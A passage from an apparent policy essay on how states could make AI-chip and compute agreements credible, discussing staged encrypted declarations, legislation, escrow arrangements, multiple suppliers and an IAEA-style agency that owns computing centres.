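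In 2019, Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a way for states to make nuclear declarations in stages. A state would commit to its whole list at the start in encrypted form, then reveal it entry by entry. Inspectors could check each entry against the original, so the state could not rewrite the list. China could reveal a few sites with each delivery of relief and would lose the secrecy of only those few if Washington stopped. The method doesn't show that the original list was complete.

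Legislation would protect China better than a president's signature, but a treaty alone would add little. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, and neither asked the Senate, which had approved both. A law that required the Commerce Department to issue licences after each clean inspection would be stronger, because a president could not repeal it alone. In late 2026, however, Congress was moving to forbid such sales. A Chinese law would reassure Washington even less, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

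A law can commit money to developing states for several years and stay in force after an election. Recent American practice has made such commitments less reliable. In September 2025 the US Supreme Court let the administration withhold about $4 billion in foreign aid that Congress had approved.

A third party can hold a payment until both sides have done what they promised, but this helps less if the giver can influence the third party. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England under Algeria's control, and the bank released the money once 52 American hostages had left Iran. In 2023 Washington allowed $6 billion of Iranian money to move from South Korea to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange. The prisoners went home, but after Hamas attacked Israel that October, the United States and Qatar agreed to keep Iran from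 spending the money.

The method also suits a single act better than a duty that lasts for years, but it could still help a developing state a great deal. If donors paid five years of support into a trust fund before the state accepted inspectors, a change of government in Washington or Berlin would no longer threaten that support. Chips are less suitable than money for this purpose, because they lose value in storage while money can earn interest.

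Having several suppliers reduces the damage from a withdrawal, even if it does not make one less likely. Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example built its systems so that it could switch to another model, and would therefore lose only 2 points to rebuilding instead of 10. With a 40 percent yearly chance of withdrawal, the service would be worth 7.5 points to it instead of 0.5. Open-weight models make good reserves because nobody can recall them. A second American company is a weaker reserve because the US government could stop both companies with one order. China can seldom line up several suppliers for the relief it values most, access to EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory, because so few companies sell them.

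An agency could also own the computing itself, as the IAEA owns nuclear fuel. The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, and a member in good standing can buy some if its usual supply is cut off for political reasons. Donors paid the $150 million cost in advance. At the prices used earlier for a shared pool, the same sum would run 2,000 advanced chips for five years. Developing states could rely on an agency's computing centre more than on a donor's servers if the agency held title to the chips and the host country gave up the right to seize or disconnect them. China would gain little, because its laboratories would not train their best models where international staff might watch.

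Even in a neutral country, the centre would not be fully independent. Switzerland is an obvious host, but the Biden administration's 2025 rule would have limited how many chips it could import. The agency would need new hardware every few years, and each purchase would probably require an American licence. Its founding members could resolve this by passing laws that exempt the agency's orders from their export controls before any developing state accepts inspectors.
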